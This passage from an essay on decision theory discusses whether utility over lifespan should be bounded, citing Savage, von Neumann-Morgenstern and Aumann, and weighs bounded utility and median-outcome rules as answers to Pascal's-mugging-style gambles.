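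There are also theoretical reasons to accept a ceiling. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. As a commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out, the utility function in Savage's theorem is always bounded. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's earlier theorem allows unbounded utility, but it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, and a prior over every possible lifespan has infinitely many. So neither theorem requires the agent to add up an infinite series of unbounded values.

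The same commenter compared the belief that each extra life must add a fixed amount of value to a mistake about speed. Speeds don't simply add up, although it seems that a ball thrown forwards from a moving vehicle must always go faster than the vehicle by the speed of the throw. If it did, there could be no maximum speed, and there is one. Values needn't simply add up either, but the analogy gives no reason to think that they don't.

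The economist Robert Aumann used the value of a good life to argue that utility has an upper limit. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises the argument, if utility has no upper limit, then for any chance of success, however small, some prize is large enough that an agent should prefer the gamble to a long and happy life. The paper replies that a long and happy life could instead have infinite utility, so that nothing is better. This blocks the gamble, but an agent that thinks this way will give up any finite good for the slightest improvement in its chance of a long and happy life. And if it values every further year equally, no finite life is the best possible, because another year would always improve it.

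That agent also loses the most from a ceiling. Suppose it is certain to live ten billion years and can take a gamble that will either kill it at once or double its lifespan. If it values every year equally, it should accept any risk of death below 50 percent. Under the formula above, it should refuse any risk greater than one in 20 million. The formula also makes year 31 worth about 94 trillion times as much as year ten billion. Someone who sincerely values every year equally would consider this wrong. One commenter insisted that you should use a bounded utility function only if your preferences really are bounded. The reply was that human preferences don't fit any utility function exactly, so anyone who adopts one has already simplified them.

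People who say they value every year equally may not mean it for numbers like 3↑↑4. A commenter noted that a brain with about 10^10 neurons has a limited number of possible states. Even if each neuron could be in 2^100 states, a life of 3↑↑4 years would have more years than the brain has states, so some states would have to repeat. For someone who values only new experiences, this would limit how much a longer life could be worth. Others answered that a mind with so much time could grow, and might find new things to do for as long as it kept growing.

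A ceiling that high would make the sums finite without solving the practical problem. If the 1,000 in the formula were 10^50, the agent would value every year almost equally in any lifespan it is likely to consider, but it would also give up a certain century for a 1 in 10^47 chance of a long enough life. If the number were 10^11, the agent would value ten billion years at almost the full rate, but it would then give up the century for a chance of slightly more than one in a billion. So the agent has to choose a number here, as it did with the exponent of its prior's tail. But this number describes what the agent wants, so the agent can choose it without pretending to know how long it will live.

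One commenter suggested a less rigid version of bounded utility, which gives some weight to achieving a large share of whatever turns out to be possible. Such an agent would ignore the mugger in an ordinary street but take him seriously after seeing the sky open, because it would have updated its beliefs in the usual way. The commenter thought this would capture our reactions better than adjusting the prior.

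Another proposal keeps the agent's beliefs and values but changes the rule for combining them. The agent would judge each option by its median outcome, the result it has an even chance of equalling or beating, instead of the average. Under the 1/t prior, the median lifespan is only two years at birth, and 60 years for an agent that has reached year 30. But the rule ignores anything with a chance below one half. The agent would choose certain death at 61 over a gamble with a 51 percent chance of death at 60 and a 49 percent chance of living ten billion years.
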